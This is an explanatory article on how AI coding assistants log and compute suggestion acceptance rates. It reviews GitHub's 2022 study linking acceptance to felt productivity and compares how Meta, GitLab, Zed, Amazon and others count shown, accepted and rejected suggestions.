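# User acceptance rates as a measure of deployed AI coding assistants

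## What an acceptance rate is and how it is logged

The most familiar form of help from an AI coding assistant is the inline suggestion. While a programmer types, a few words or lines of suggested code appear in grey at the cursor, and the programmer can accept them, usually by pressing Tab, or ignore them. The editor sends a timestamped record of these events, called telemetry, to the assistant's maker. The maker uses it to compute the acceptance rate, which is the number of suggestions users accepted divided by the number shown.

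Companies have logged whether users accept suggestions for as long as they have offered AI coding assistants. GitHub, the code-hosting company that Microsoft owns, opened a technical preview of its assistant Copilot in 2021. The preview's terms, *Additional telemetry*, listed accepted and dismissed suggestions among the events that GitHub collected, shared with OpenAI and used to improve the product.

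Companies want acceptance rates because the data is easy to collect and comes from people's actual work. The editor has to register the Tab key anyway, and data arrives throughout the day from everyone who leaves telemetry on. LeadDev, a trade publication, wrote that the measure became popular because it was easy to build in and because, when companies first adopted these tools, any signal was better than none.

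The alternative is an offline test, in which a model completes stored code with no user present. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) points out that a long completion has many acceptable answers and no simple way to mark them automatically. The paper also cites IntelliCode, an older Microsoft tool that ranked method calls. The right call was among its top five 90% of the time in offline tests, but 70% of the time in real use. Running the completed code against a project's own tests shows whether it works, but GitHub's *The road to better completions* (October 2025) reports that such results do not always match what developers prefer. GitHub therefore finishes with an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or the new model. According to its *Application card* for inline suggestions, GitHub compares acceptance rate, shown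 rate, edit quality and retention.

### From keystroke to log entry

A coding assistant can offer a completion when a programmer pauses while typing. Chromium's source code (2025) sets this pause at 200 milliseconds for the assistant in Chrome's developer tools. The program then logs a request, even when it can answer from a stored copy without calling the model. GitHub's 2022 event list starts one step earlier, with an "opportunity", a point at which the editor and the Copilot plugin determine that a completion might be appropriate.

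VS Code's *Open Source AI Editor* (2025) describes how Copilot in Microsoft's code editor can reuse a suggestion instead of requesting a new one. The extension first checks whether the user is typing along with the previous suggestion and, if so, keeps showing it. Otherwise it looks for a cached suggestion, then for a request from the last keystroke that is still running. It gathers context from the open files and sends a new prompt only if all of these checks fail. This saves time but makes it less clear what counts as one suggestion, since the same grey text can remain through several keystrokes.

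Many suggestions never appear on screen. *The lifecycle of a code AI completion* (Spiess, 2023) describes how this usually happens in Cody, Sourcegraph's assistant. A developer pauses halfway through a line, which prompts the assistant to send a request, but resumes typing before the suggestion arrives. Chromium's assistant drops a suggestion if the cursor has moved since the request, or if the suggestion repeats code already in the file. In all these cases the log contains a request but no corresponding display.

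If the answer is not discarded, the assistant shows it as grey text. Chromium's assistant waits until at least 500 milliseconds after the request to show it. This event is called "SuggestionDisplayed" in the companion file that defines the log (Chromium, 2025), and the program sends the delay with it. GitHub's equivalent event is "shown".

When a suggestion appears, the programmer presses Tab, presses Escape, keeps typing or moves the cursor away. Every product logs Tab as an acceptance ("SuggestionAccepted" in Chromium, "accepted" at GitHub). Logging of the other three actions varies by product. In Chromium's code, Escape clears the text and logs nothing, and the companion file defines no rejection event, so an analyst can count rejections only by subtracting acceptances from displays.

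VS Code keeps a more detailed record, with three possible outcomes for each suggestion defined in a Microsoft interface file. "Accepted" and "Rejected" each require an explicit action by the user. "Ignored" covers the rest, with a flag for whether the user's typing disagreed with the suggestion and, where applicable, a pointer to the suggestion that replaced it. The file also provides for partial acceptance, by word or by line, so each assistant's maker has to decide whether taking one word of a three-line suggestion counts as an acceptance. AWS's *Identificazione delle azioni di utenti specifici con Amazon CloudWatch Logs*, an Italian edition of the documentation, lists four outcomes for Amazon's assistant, Q Developer: ACCEPT, REJECT, DISCARD and EMPTY.

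Some assistants also log what happens to a suggestion after the user accepts it. Q Developer logs what percentage of a snippet the user later changed. In the version that Ziegler and colleagues studied, Copilot checked whether the accepted text was still in the file after 30, 120, 300 and 600 seconds.

### The basic formulas

Four measures come out of these entries.

- Shown rate = shown suggestions ÷ opportunities
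- Acceptance rate = accepted suggestions ÷ shown suggestions
- Dwell time = time of the user's next action − time at which the suggestion appeared
- Retention after *T* seconds = accepted suggestions still in the file after *T* seconds ÷ accepted suggestions

Measuring retention requires a rule for deciding whether a suggestion is still in the file. Ziegler and colleagues, who call retention "persistence", use two. The strict rule counts a suggestion only if no character has changed. The lenient rule allows a Levenshtein distance of less than 33%, where the distance is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. Makers can also count characters instead of suggestions, which gives long suggestions more weight.

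Dwell time is easy to overinterpret, because grey text may stay at the cursor for ten seconds while the programmer reads it closely or while she answers a colleague. A short dwell time is better evidence that she did not read the suggestion, since nobody can read three lines of code in a tenth of a second. *Reading between the lines* (2024), a study of how programmers work with Copilot, mentions a similar metric, "time to accept" (the time a suggestion remains on screen), among those that give only partial information.

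The shown rate multiplied by the acceptance rate gives the number of accepted suggestions per opportunity, so a company can change that number by changing either rate.

### One log, three rates

Suppose an assistant's log for one day holds 1,000 requests. The editor cancelled 300 of them before anything appeared, because the user had moved on. It displayed the other 700. Of those, 200 vanished at the very next keystroke. Users accepted 140. (The figures are invented.)

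Dividing the 140 acceptances by all 1,000 requests gives an acceptance rate of 14%. That figure suits someone who pays for the model, since each request may cost money whether or not the user sees the result. The usual definition divides by the 700 displayed suggestions, which gives 20%, and GitHub used it for the 27% it reported for Copilot in 2022. The rate rises to 28% if only the 500 suggestions that outlasted the next keystroke are counted, on the grounds that nobody had a chance to read the others. Some makers use a similar rule. Sourcegraph's *Cody metrics* counts a suggestion only if it stayed on screen for 750 milliseconds or the user accepted it.

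Two companies could correctly report acceptance rates of 20% and 28% for the same assistant on the same day if they count different suggestions as shown. Comparing products' rates means little until both companies have stated which suggestions they count.

The acceptance rate can mislead even when its definition is fixed. With the 700-suggestion denominator, if the editor waited slightly longer before displaying anything, the 200 short-lived suggestions would never appear. If users still accepted 140, the rate would rise from 20% to 28% with no change to the model. The rate can also fall while users accept more suggestions. If a faster model answered all 300 of the cancelled requests in time and users accepted 30 of the extra suggestions, the number accepted would rise from 140 to 170, but the rate would fall to 17% because the denominator would grow to 1,000.

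### Four meanings of a rejection

In the invented log, 560 suggestions were shown but not accepted. These were not necessarily all rejections, because at least four different events can produce such an entry. Some dashboards do report rejections; GitLab's *Code suggestions* lists a rejected count beside the shown and accepted counts.

A programmer may never have seen a suggestion that the log records as refused, because it appeared only briefly between two keystrokes or because she was looking at the keyboard or another window. A log that counts cancelled requests as refusals will include more such cases.

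A developer may notice the grey text of a suggestion but not read it because she already knows what she wants to write. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) calls a rejection without reading a "blind rejection", and the term applies equally well to suggestions she never saw. Neither kind of rejection provides any information about the quality of the suggested code.

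The developer may have read the suggestion and decided against it. People usually have this kind of rejection in mind when they treat the acceptance rate as a measure of the model's quality. Even then, the code could be correct but not what she needed on that line.

A programmer may also read a suggestion, agree with it and type it herself. Many logs do not count typing through as an acceptance, so a suggestion that gave her exactly what she wanted is logged as a failure. If this happened with 60 of the 560 suggestions logged as not accepted, the assistant was right at least 200 times in 700, or 29%, while the logged acceptance rate is still 20%.

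Log entries rarely show whether the user never saw a suggestion, saw it but did not read it, or refused it. "Ignored, typing disagreed" is compatible with all three. Pressing Escape is stronger evidence that the user noticed the text, though people also press it by reflex to clear the screen. Terms can vary even within a single document. GitHub's *Application card* covers both code suggestions and a feature that completes the descriptions of pull requests, which are proposals to merge a change into a project. It uses "ignores" when a user types on past a code suggestion, but "rejects" when a user does the same with a suggested description.

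### What GitHub tells its customers

Companies that buy Copilot get a dashboard where managers can track the acceptance rate. GitHub's reference page defines the rate as the percentage of suggestions that users accepted, and the neighbouring entry shows that the counts are of suggestions "shown and accepted". The definition doesn't specify how long a suggestion must stay on screen to count.

GitHub's current guide says a high acceptance rate indicates that suggestions are "relevant and useful", and it recommends the trend in the rate to managers who ask whether developers trust Copilot's output. A companion article from GitHub describes a rising rate as a sign of growing trust and usefulness. It gives more explanations for a falling rate, including mismatched suggestions, friction in the workflow and faulty configuration, and advises managers to check software versions and encourage feedback.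 Both pages caution managers to look for patterns across several measures and suggest considering surveys alongside the dashboard.

Tracking the acceptance rate within one company is sounder than comparing products, since the counting rule is more likely to stay the same. GitHub says that a fall may have a technical cause but doesn't give the same warning about a rise, although waiting longer to show suggestions would raise the rate. If the rate goes up in the month of a Copilot update, a manager can't tell from the dashboard whether the suggestions improved or the timing changed. GitHub is less cautious in its customer guide than its model builders were in 2025, when they wrote that heavy reliance on acceptance could favour short and simple suggestions.

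The dashboard's coverage is also limited because most of its figures depend on telemetry from the user's editor, which users can switch off and company networks can block. GitHub can still count many of the affected users as active from its own servers, but without the telemetry it can't tell what they did with each suggestion.

GitHub's exported data also contain a broader acceptance count, which includes code from the chat panel. This count rises by one when a user presses the Copy button, but not when they copy the same code with Ctrl+C.

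Coding agents, which edit files and run commands over many steps to carry out a task, have largely replaced the Tab key with other ways of accepting code. The user answers an approval prompt, keeps or undoes a set of edits, or merges a finished change. GitHub's *Lines of Code metrics* states that agents do not follow a "suggest then accept" flow, and its sample log shows agent edits adding 2,342 lines of code with an acceptance count of 0.

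## GitHub's 2022 study of acceptance and felt productivity

Much of the case for the acceptance rate comes from one GitHub study. By 2022, several teams were already counting how often users accepted a suggestion, assuming that a tool that contributed more code helped them more. Ziegler and colleagues thought this assumption needed evidence. They asked Copilot users how productive the assistant made them feel, then searched the users' telemetry for the measure that correlated best with their answers.

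### The survey

GitHub emailed a questionnaire to 17,420 people in Copilot's free technical preview who had agreed to receive messages. Answers arrived between 10 February and 6 March 2022. The team could match 2,047 responses, from about 12% of the people emailed, to four weeks of telemetry ending on 12 February.

The paper's introduction gives a different count, 2,631 survey responses, and doesn't account for the other 584. Perhaps the team couldn't link any telemetry to those people. The correlations rest on even fewer people. The main one uses 1,780, so that is the number to quote beside the result. A review table in *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) lists 17,420 users as "analyzed", although that figure includes everyone who didn't respond to the survey email.

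Respondents rated their agreement with 12 statements on a scale from 1 to 5. One was "I am more productive when using GitHub Copilot". The other 11 covered topics such as frustration, staying in the flow, time spent searching for examples and speed on repetitive tasks. Only one was about code quality, specifically whether the code was better than what the respondent would have written without Copilot. People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the rest, so the team averaged all 12 into a single score. "Felt productivity" here means that score, which mostly reflects how fast and pleasant the work seemed.

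### What happened to the suggestions

The telemetry shows how many suggestions remained at each step, from the moment Copilot could have offered one until ten minutes after the user pressed Tab. Under the lenient retention rule, a suggestion counts as "mostly unchanged" if less than a third of its text was edited.

| Events per user over four weeks | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities | 13,085 | 8,686 |
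| Suggestions shown | 1,872 | 1,276 |
| Suggestions accepted | 504 | 293 |
| Unchanged after 30 seconds | 329 | 178 |
| Unchanged after 10 minutes | 241 | 125 |
| Mostly unchanged after 10 minutes | 382 | 222 |

Copilot showed a suggestion at about one opportunity in seven, and users accepted 27% of the suggestions they saw. Within 30 seconds, users had edited or deleted about a third of the accepted suggestions, and fewer than half were intact after ten minutes. Most of the edits were small, though, since 76% of accepted suggestions still passed the lenient rule after ten minutes.

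The 27% usually quoted for early Copilot is total acceptances divided by total suggestions shown, which gives heavy users more weight. The median user accepted 24%. The figure also covers only people who volunteered to answer a survey, and they accepted suggestions slightly more often than users overall. Among all Copilot users in the United States, the rate over the same four weeks was between about 21% and 24%.

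### Acceptance and felt productivity

Ziegler and colleagues compared each usage measure with the productivity score using Pearson's correlation coefficient, which is 0 when two quantities have no linear relationship and 1 when they rise together along a straight line. Acceptance rate had the highest correlation, at 0.24. With 1,780 people, a correlation this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

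The relationship is still weak. The square of the correlation coefficient is about 0.06, so a linear relationship with acceptance rate accounts for about 6% of the variation in how productive people felt. A user whose acceptance rate was one standard deviation above the average scored about 0.13 points higher on the five-point scale. If both measures follow a bell curve, the user with the higher acceptance rate in a randomly chosen pair will also feel more productive about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

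Measures of volume correlated less with felt productivity than did the share of suggestions users accepted, which was itself only weakly correlated. The number of suggestions a user accepted in the four weeks correlated at 0.11, the number shown at 0.01, and accepted characters per hour at 0.16. The average length of an accepted suggestion correlated at 0.03.

Combining measures barely improved predictions of felt productivity. The best addition to the acceptance rate, the number of suggestions shown per hour, reduced the remaining squared error by about a quarter of one percent. The paper also reports that a blend of all the measures explains 43.2% of the variance. This almost certainly means variance among the usage measures themselves, which overlap heavily, because nothing else in the study suggests that they could predict 43% of the variance in felt productivity.

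### Acceptance against retention

According to the abstract, acceptance drives felt productivity, "rather than more specific metrics regarding the persistence of completions". The team had expected retention to track felt productivity better. Acceptance ought to be a cruder measure because it ignores the time users waste reading and removing suggestions that they accept and then have to delete. How far the data support the finding depends on what the number of retained suggestions is divided by.

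| Suggestions counted | Correlation when divided by shown | Correlation when divided by accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 0.24 | – |
| Mostly unchanged after 30 seconds | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Unchanged after 30 seconds | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Mostly unchanged after 10 minutes | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Unchanged after 10 minutes | 0.17 | 0.00 |

Acceptance leads retention by only 0.24 to 0.23 when both measures use suggestions shown as the denominator. The lead is larger against the paper's main retention rates, in the right-hand column, but those use suggestions accepted as the denominator. A programmer who accepts 2 suggestions out of 100 and keeps both therefore has a perfect retention rate, even though Copilot was useless to her 98 times.

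That near-tie is also weak evidence for retention, because the retention measure mostly repeats the acceptance rate. For any user, retained suggestions per shown suggestion equals the acceptance rate multiplied by the share of accepted suggestions that last. Users differed a great deal in how often they accepted suggestions, but much less in how much of the accepted code survived roughly intact (86% after 30 seconds, with a standard deviation of 8 points).

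The claim that acceptance beats retention is therefore too broad. If GitHub had counted only the suggestions that lasted and divided by the same number of displays, the result would have tracked how productive users felt almost as well as the acceptance rate did. But among accepted suggestions, the proportion that lasted was nearly unrelated to felt productivity. GitHub's researchers think this is natural for the longer intervals, because after a few minutes users see accepted text as part of the program and no longer connect later edits with Copilot. These results don't make retention a worse guide to code quality, because the study compared both measures with users' feelings, and a user can feel well served by code that a colleague has to repair a month later.

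### Why a flawed suggestion can still help

"Coding is not typing," Ziegler and colleagues explain. In their view, a rough draft the programmer can tinker with may be worth more than a perfect but obvious line that saves a few keystrokes. GitHub's *Research* (2022), a blog post about the study, makes the same point from experience. Its author, working without Copilot on a flight with no internet, missed the rough attempts that needed adapting more than the brackets it reliably closed.

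The paper's appendix includes an example that a programmer posted online. They began a function to evaluate a polynomial, and Copilot filled in a working version. The programmer wanted Horner's method, a particular way of doing the calculation, so they deleted the code and added "horner" to the function's name. Copilot then produced the right method with one small error. The programmer was pleased, but a strict retention count would treat both attempts as failures because the first was deleted and the second needed a fix.

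This explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the result was known, and the study doesn't test it. Enthusiasm could produce the same correlation, since someone who likes Copilot may both accept more suggestions and rate their own productivity higher.

For *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists*, O'Brien, Parker and colleagues (2025) gave an adapted version of GitHub's questionnaire to scientists who write code, and analysed 868 responses from the summer of 2025. The best single predictor of felt productivity was the number of lines of generated code respondents said they usually accepted at once (a correlation of 0.31, or just under 10% of the variance). Scientists who used testing, code review and similar checks less also felt more productive. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that their respondents may judge productivity by how much code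 they generate rather than how much they validate.

Unlike GitHub's study, their survey had no telemetry, and most of their respondents used ChatGPT. They also asked about the size of what people accept rather than the share. Size hardly mattered in the Copilot data. Their survey still adds to the suspicion that people can feel more productive without having checked whether the code is right.

### Language, weekday and habit

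Acceptance rates also varied for reasons largely unrelated to model quality. JavaScript and Python users accepted a larger share of suggestions than TypeScript users. The paper's tentative explanation is that older completion tools deduce completions from the types a programmer declares, so a language model adds more in languages without such declarations. Differences between languages account for only 17% of the variance that acceptance explains, so they don't explain away the main result.

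The pattern over the week was regular. For users in the United States, the average acceptance rate was:

- 21.2% in weekday working hours (7 am to 4 pm Pacific time)
- 23.0% in weekday evenings, nights and early mornings
- 23.5% at weekends

The average acceptance rate is high on weekends largely because different people are coding, perhaps on personal projects that are easier to suggest code for. Ziegler and colleagues fitted a model that separated the effect of the hour from the effect of each person's coding habits. Being in working hours changed the rate by only 0.1 percentage points, which the team could not distinguish from zero. People who coded mainly in working hours accepted up to 3.6 points less than people who mostly coded at other times. Everyone also accepted more, by up to about 2 points, at the times when they usually coded, so a weekday programmer who coded on a Saturday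 tended to accept less than usual.

This makes it hard to compare acceptance rates from different periods. The gap between working hours and weekends is about 11% of the lower rate, even with the same model. That is close to the 12% rise that GitHub announced for a new completion model in 2025. An A/B test avoids the problem because random assignment gives both versions a similar mix of people and hours. But a manager watching a dashboard could mistake the effect of, say, a new team of contractors for a change in the assistant.

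### The faulty Tab key and the halved suggestion

GitHub's study acknowledges that it found a correlation and did not show that accepting suggestions makes anyone more productive, although the word "drives" in its abstract implies this. It gives the example of a developer whose faulty Tab key accidentally accepts 80% of suggestions, which would raise her acceptance rate without making her work faster. The rate can indicate something useful only while people accept suggestions because they want them. According to LeadDev's *The rise* (2025), some engineering leaders have set mandates around the acceptance rate itself, which gives developers a reason to accept suggestions they don't want.

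Felt productivity may also differ from actual productivity. The GitHub study cites an earlier experiment in which people liked Copilot but finished their tasks no faster. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) similarly warns that, in this whole line of research, what developers report need not match what they ship.

Another limit is that the study covered a single assistant with a single model. GitHub changed neither the model nor the way it built prompts during the four weeks, so every difference in acceptance came from the users, their projects and their habits. The correlation of 0.24 shows that, among people using the same model, those who accept a larger share of suggestions feel somewhat more productive. It can't show that the same people would feel more productive with a model whose suggestions they accepted more often, which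 a company needs to know when choosing between two models. Ziegler and colleagues nevertheless recommend the acceptance rate for comparing small changes to a model. That advice may well be sound, but it needs evidence from outside this study.

They do not recommend it as the only criterion, because it is easy to raise artificially. Their example is to cut each suggestion in half and offer the two parts one after the other. Suppose Copilot shows 100 suggestions and users accept 27. After the change, users see 100 first halves, accept 27 of them, and then see and accept the 27 second halves. The log now holds 54 acceptances out of 127 displays, and the rate has gone from 27% to 43%. Exactly the same code ends up in the file, and users have pressed Tab twice as often to get it. (The sums assume that people judge a first half as they would have judged the whole.)

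Counting characters would help, because the total doesn't depend on how the assistant splits the text. By 2025 GitHub was reporting accepted and retained characters alongside its acceptance rate. Measuring retention per shown suggestion would not help, since both halves of a split suggestion would stay in the file and count separately. This kind of distortion can also arise without deliberate cheating. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024) credits the GitHub study with proposing acceptance as a proxy, then cites a finding by Hussein Mozannar and colleagues that optimising for it leads to shorter and typically less useful suggestions.

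The study also warns that a single overall rate favours the most popular languages and editors, so a change could raise that rate while making Copilot worse for a minority of users. It suggests breaking the figures down by group and holding back changes that harm any group.

### The later version and its readers

*Measuring GitHub Copilot's Impact on Productivity*, a revised account of the study, appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine. It keeps the 0.24 correlation, the 2,631 responses and the rates by time of week. It leaves out the halved suggestions, the finding about habitual hours, and the section on limits, including the faulty Tab key. A "Key Insights" box at the top includes the claim that tools such as Copilot have "a big impact on developer productivity". A correlation with questionnaire answers is not enough to establish this.

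Junior developers both accept more suggestions and report larger gains, but the revision shows that experience alone does not explain the link. The correlation appears in every experience group, ranging from 0.135 among people with no professional experience to 0.265 among those with six to ten years. A footnote adds that acceptance has risen since early 2022 because of better models and prompts. The revision's figure of 312 accepted suggestions per user per day is an error, since the average user accepted only 504 in the whole four weeks. The original gives 31 per day.

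*Sea Change in Software Development* (Dohmke, Iansiti and Richards, 2023) called the correlation "strong" and used the acceptance rate as its indicator of productivity for 934,533 Copilot users. Dohmke was GitHub's chief executive at the time. Users accepted about 30% of suggestions, and the rate rose over the months. The least active fifth of developers accepted 31.9%, against 26.2% for the most active fifth. The paper interpreted these figures as productivity gains that grow with time and are largest for less experienced developers. The telemetry establishes only the acceptance rates, however. The inference to productivity rests on the earlier survey, in which acceptance accounted for 6% of the variation in how productive people felt, and the rise over time has other possible explanations, such as users growing less careful. A footnote in the paper mentions ongoing research into whether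 developers rely too much on acceptance rates.

The stronger reading is still in use. GitHub's current guide to running a Copilot trial lists the acceptance rate as a measure of "productivity and satisfaction", alongside surveys and internal feedback. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) cites the 2022 study as showing that acceptance "strongly correlates" with perceived productivity, but doesn't give the coefficient.

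## Which suggestions count as shown: the rules used by Meta, GitLab and code editors

GitHub counted every suggestion that appeared, however briefly, when it reported a 27% acceptance rate for early Copilot. Other makers exclude some of the suggestions that appear, which can change the rate by several points even though users see the same text.

### Meta's 750 milliseconds

Meta finished rolling out CodeCompose, a coding assistant for its own programmers, in the spring of 2023. Meta counted a suggestion as shown only if it stayed on screen for at least 750 milliseconds, so that the developer had "a chance to see and comprehend" it. *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (Murali, Maddila and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work at Google for this practice. The paper reports that CodeCompose made 4.5 million such suggestions to 16,000 developers in nine languages, and that the developers accepted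 22% of them.

CodeCompose needs some rule of this kind because it requests suggestions after a pause of only 20 milliseconds at certain characters, such as an opening bracket or an equals sign. Even fast typists usually leave longer gaps between keystrokes, so a suggestion can appear while a programmer is halfway through a line she has already worked out, and vanish when she types the next letter. Counting that suggestion would log a rejection, though she probably never read it.

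Murali and colleagues don't say how many brief displays they left out, so the acceptance rate over all displays is unknown. It could be much lower than the reported 22%. Users accepted about 990,000 of the 4.5 million suggestions counted. If another 1.5 million suggestions were displayed briefly and none were accepted, the rate over all displays would be 16.5%. With another 4.5 million, it would be 11%.

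People read ordinary prose at roughly four words a second, so the 750-millisecond threshold allows time to read about three words. CodeCompose's suggestions are short because they stop at the end of the line, but developers will still have only glanced at some of those that count as shown. For comparison, Al Awad and colleagues set their threshold for a blind rejection at 0.3 seconds.

As the paper words it, Meta's rule also leaves out suggestions that developers accepted in less than 750 milliseconds. Sourcegraph uses the same threshold for Cody but keeps quick acceptances. Suppose that the 200 short-lived suggestions in the first section's invented log vanished within 750 milliseconds, and that 20 of the 140 acceptances were equally fast. Sourcegraph's rule would still give 28%, but Meta's, taken literally, would give 120 out of 480, or 25%. Meta may make the same exception in its software,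 but the paper doesn't mention one.

Acceptance at Meta varied by language, from 17% for Rust to 22% for Python and for Hack, a language Meta developed from PHP. Weighting each language's rate by its number of suggestions gives about 21%, so the published total of 22% is only just within rounding error.

### GitLab's two corrections

GitLab, which hosts code much as GitHub does, had to remove unseen suggestions from its count. Its original telemetry plan, *Observability*, helps explain why they were included. The editor extension kept running totals of requests, acceptances and errors, and sent them with its next request. The plan had no total for suggestions shown on screen, so GitLab had to use the number of requests instead.

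GitLab used to count requests that its extension had cancelled as suggestions the user had seen and rejected. The merge request (GitLab's term for a pull request) *fix(telemetry): only count suggestions shown to the user* removes cancelled requests from the count, which, according to its description, makes the acceptance rate "more realistic".

Sending the totals with the next request created a smaller gap. If a programmer accepted a suggestion and then closed the editor, the server never received that acceptance. The plan proposed a separate message for such cases but put it off as "nice to have".

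The second fault was that the extension logged a display even when the model returned nothing, as it sometimes did. GitLab's *refactor(telemetry): Stop reporting show events for empty suggestions* made the extension check whether there is any text to show and, if not, log "suggestion_not_provided". A sample log from September 2023 contains this entry where the old code would have recorded a display that no user could have accepted.

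Neither merge request gives the acceptance rate before and after the change. In the invented log of 1,000 requests, dropping the 300 cancelled requests raises the rate from 14% to 20%. If 70 of the remaining 700 were empty answers, dropping those too would raise it to 22%. Together, the two updates would raise the rate by more than half even though the assistant offered the same code.

Zed, another code editor, reports each unused suggestion, including those the user never saw, with a yes-or-no field called "was_shown". Before Brunsfeld, Sloan and colleagues made this change in *Report discarded zeta predictions and indicate whether they were shown*, Zed dropped unused suggestions without reporting them. The code calls the record a "rejection" whether or not the suggestion was shown, so an analyst who counted the records and overlooked the field would repeat GitLab's first mistake.

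### How the editor produces wrong entries

Even when a suggestion did appear, the editor can log the wrong outcome. Some errors add rejections by counting displays that the user never judged separately. Others hide acceptances by logging a rejection when the user wanted the suggestion. In the invented log, with 140 acceptances out of 700 displays, 50 spurious displays would lower the rate from 20% to 18.7%, while mislabelling 50 acceptances as rejections would lower it to 12.9%. At a rate of 20%, one hidden acceptance lowers the rate by about as much as five spurious displays.

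Text that changes at the next keystroke is the most obvious source of spurious displays. Suppose a programmer types "tot", the assistant offers a new completion after each letter, and she accepts the third. Counting each completion as a separate suggestion gives one acceptance and two rejections, although she never turned anything down. A minimum display time removes most of these entries. VS Code also lets the assistant's maker link each replaced suggestion to its successor and count the whole chain once. Microsoft's interface file also has a setting, off by default, that keeps the text in place while the user types along with it.

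Stored suggestions can have a similar effect. Continue, an open-source coding assistant, reuses a completion when the cursor returns to the same position, so a suggestion can reappear after the user presses Backspace. CodeCompose also stores suggestions, because developers often trigger duplicate requests as they type and erase code. If a programmer sees a suggestion she doesn't want, mistypes a letter, deletes the letter and sees the same suggestion again, the log may contain two rejections for one decision. A minimum display time won't prevent this if she pauses long enough both times. Sourcegraph's definition counts "distinct" suggestion events, which would solve the problem only if the repeated suggestion kept its original identifier.

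Many logs don't count it as an acceptance when a user types out the suggested text by hand, so they overcount rejections and undercount acceptances. Meta's 750-millisecond threshold doesn't remove these cases, since typing out a line usually takes longer than that. VS Code's flag is more useful because it records whether the user's typing disagreed with an ignored suggestion. If the flag is false, the user may have typed the suggested text or moved the cursor away without typing anything.

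When programmers accept suggestions word by word, a log that records only complete acceptances can make a partly used suggestion look like a refusal. This happens if, for example, a programmer takes four words of a five-word suggestion and types the last one differently. Counting each word as an acceptance would instead record four acceptances for one displayed suggestion. VS Code sends the assistant the number of characters the user has accepted, so the assistant's maker can count partial acceptances. Sourcegraph does this in its weighted acceptance rate, which divides accepted characters by suggested characters. Taking 45 characters of a 60-character suggestion adds 45 to the numerator and 60 to the denominator.

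Very short acceptances can also go unrecorded when a tool filters out ordinary keystrokes. *CodeWatcher* (Basha, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes a research tool that records activity in VS Code and, for this reason, logs an accepted suggestion only if the text is longer than three characters. Accepting ");" to close a statement, for example, leaves no record. Because CodeWatcher doesn't log displays or rejections, the missing acceptances aren't counted as rejections, and its data alone can't yield an acceptance rate.

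Competition for the Tab key is harder to sort out. Many editors had a completion menu, a drop-down list of names that fit at the cursor, long before they had grey text, and Tab may accept either a menu item or the grey text. If a programmer presses Tab to accept the assistant's suggestion but gets the menu item instead, the assistant's log counts an intended acceptance as a rejection. Developers at Meta complained that the two systems seemed to compete with each other.

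Amazon's toolkit for JetBrains editors could log a suggestion as rejected even when the user had accepted it and the code had gone into the file. In *fix an issue where user action is accept but telemetry is reject*, andrewyuq (2025) traced the error to a case where the user had set Tab to favour Amazon's suggestions. While a suggestion was showing, the user kept typing and the editor's own menu opened over the same spot; typing "p" in Java, for instance, brings up "public". Pressing Tab to accept Amazon's suggestion closed the menu, and inserting the code moved the cursor. The toolkit treated this movement as the user leaving the suggestion, so it cancelled the suggestion and reported a rejection. Amazon merged the fix in February 2025.

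Tab can also produce false acceptances when a programmer presses it to indent a line just as grey text appears. *Full Line Code Completion* (Semenkin, Bibaev and colleagues, 2024) describes a short delay added to the JetBrains assistant of that name to prevent this. The assistant reserves Tab for grey text by default, even when the menu is open, but users can choose another key. Sourcegraph leaves out events from VS Code installations with another completion provider enabled, because it can't easily tell which suggestion was Cody's.

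Escape also closes menus and search boxes, and programmers who use Vim-style key commands press it constantly to stop inserting text. If a suggestion is on screen at the time, the editor may log an explicit rejection even if the user pressed Escape for another reason. This inflates the category of rejections that analysts have most reason to trust, since VS Code's "Rejected" is supposed to mean that the user deliberately refused the suggestion.

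When a programmer switches to her browser, a suggestion left in the editor may stay on screen for minutes or disappear at once. Either way, it can inflate the count of rejections if she never read it, and if it stays on screen, it easily passes a 750-millisecond test. CodeWatcher records when the editor loses and regains focus, so an analyst could subtract the time away. In its developers' tests, CodeWatcher caught every switch, but 13% of the focus events it logged were wrong. A switch also doesn't prove that the programmer ignored the suggestion, because she may have gone to look up a function it contained.

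Finally, a log can record a slow acceptance as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) is an open recipe for training a completion model on users' decisions. Its modified version of Continue reports "accepted=True" when the user presses Tab and "accepted=False" if ten seconds pass without a Tab or the user makes any other edit. If a programmer studies a suggestion for twelve seconds before pressing Tab, the system has already reported a rejection. Unless something later corrects the entry, the log contains a false rejection and omits an acceptance. This error is especially likely to affect students, who can be slow to accept suggestions.

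The "any other edit" clause also wrongly counts people who type through a suggestion as rejecting it. Such mistakes matter more here than on a dashboard because the recipe uses the label as a reward, which would train the model to avoid code that takes time to check. This effect is untested because RLinf had too few real users and scored completions with another language model in its experiment.

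### How current tools separate the outcomes

Toolmakers differ most in how they treat ignored suggestions. The table shows which suggestions each tool counts or logs and how it classifies ignored ones.

| Tool | Suggestions counted or logged | Outcomes | Where an ignored suggestion goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeCompose (Murali and colleagues) | On screen for at least 750 ms | Accepted, rejected | Not accepted, if it lasted 750 ms |
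| Cody (Sourcegraph) | On screen for at least 750 ms, or accepted sooner | Accepted or not, plus characters accepted | Not accepted, if it lasted 750 ms |
| GitLab | Shown to the user | Accepted, rejected | Probably rejected |
| Copilot dashboard (GitHub) | Shown, with no minimum time stated | Accepted or not | Not accepted |
| Full Line Code Completion (Semenkin and colleagues) | Shown, with no minimum time stated | Selected or not | Not selected |
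| VS Code interface (Microsoft) | The assistant's maker decides | Accepted, Rejected, Ignored | Ignored |
| Amazon's assistant (AWS) | Includes empty and discarded answers | ACCEPT, REJECT, DISCARD, EMPTY | Probably REJECT |
| Zed (Brunsfeld and colleagues) | All, with unseen ones labelled | Accepted, discarded after display, discarded unseen | Discarded after display |
| Modified Continue (RLinf) | All that users respond to or leave for ten seconds | True, false | False |

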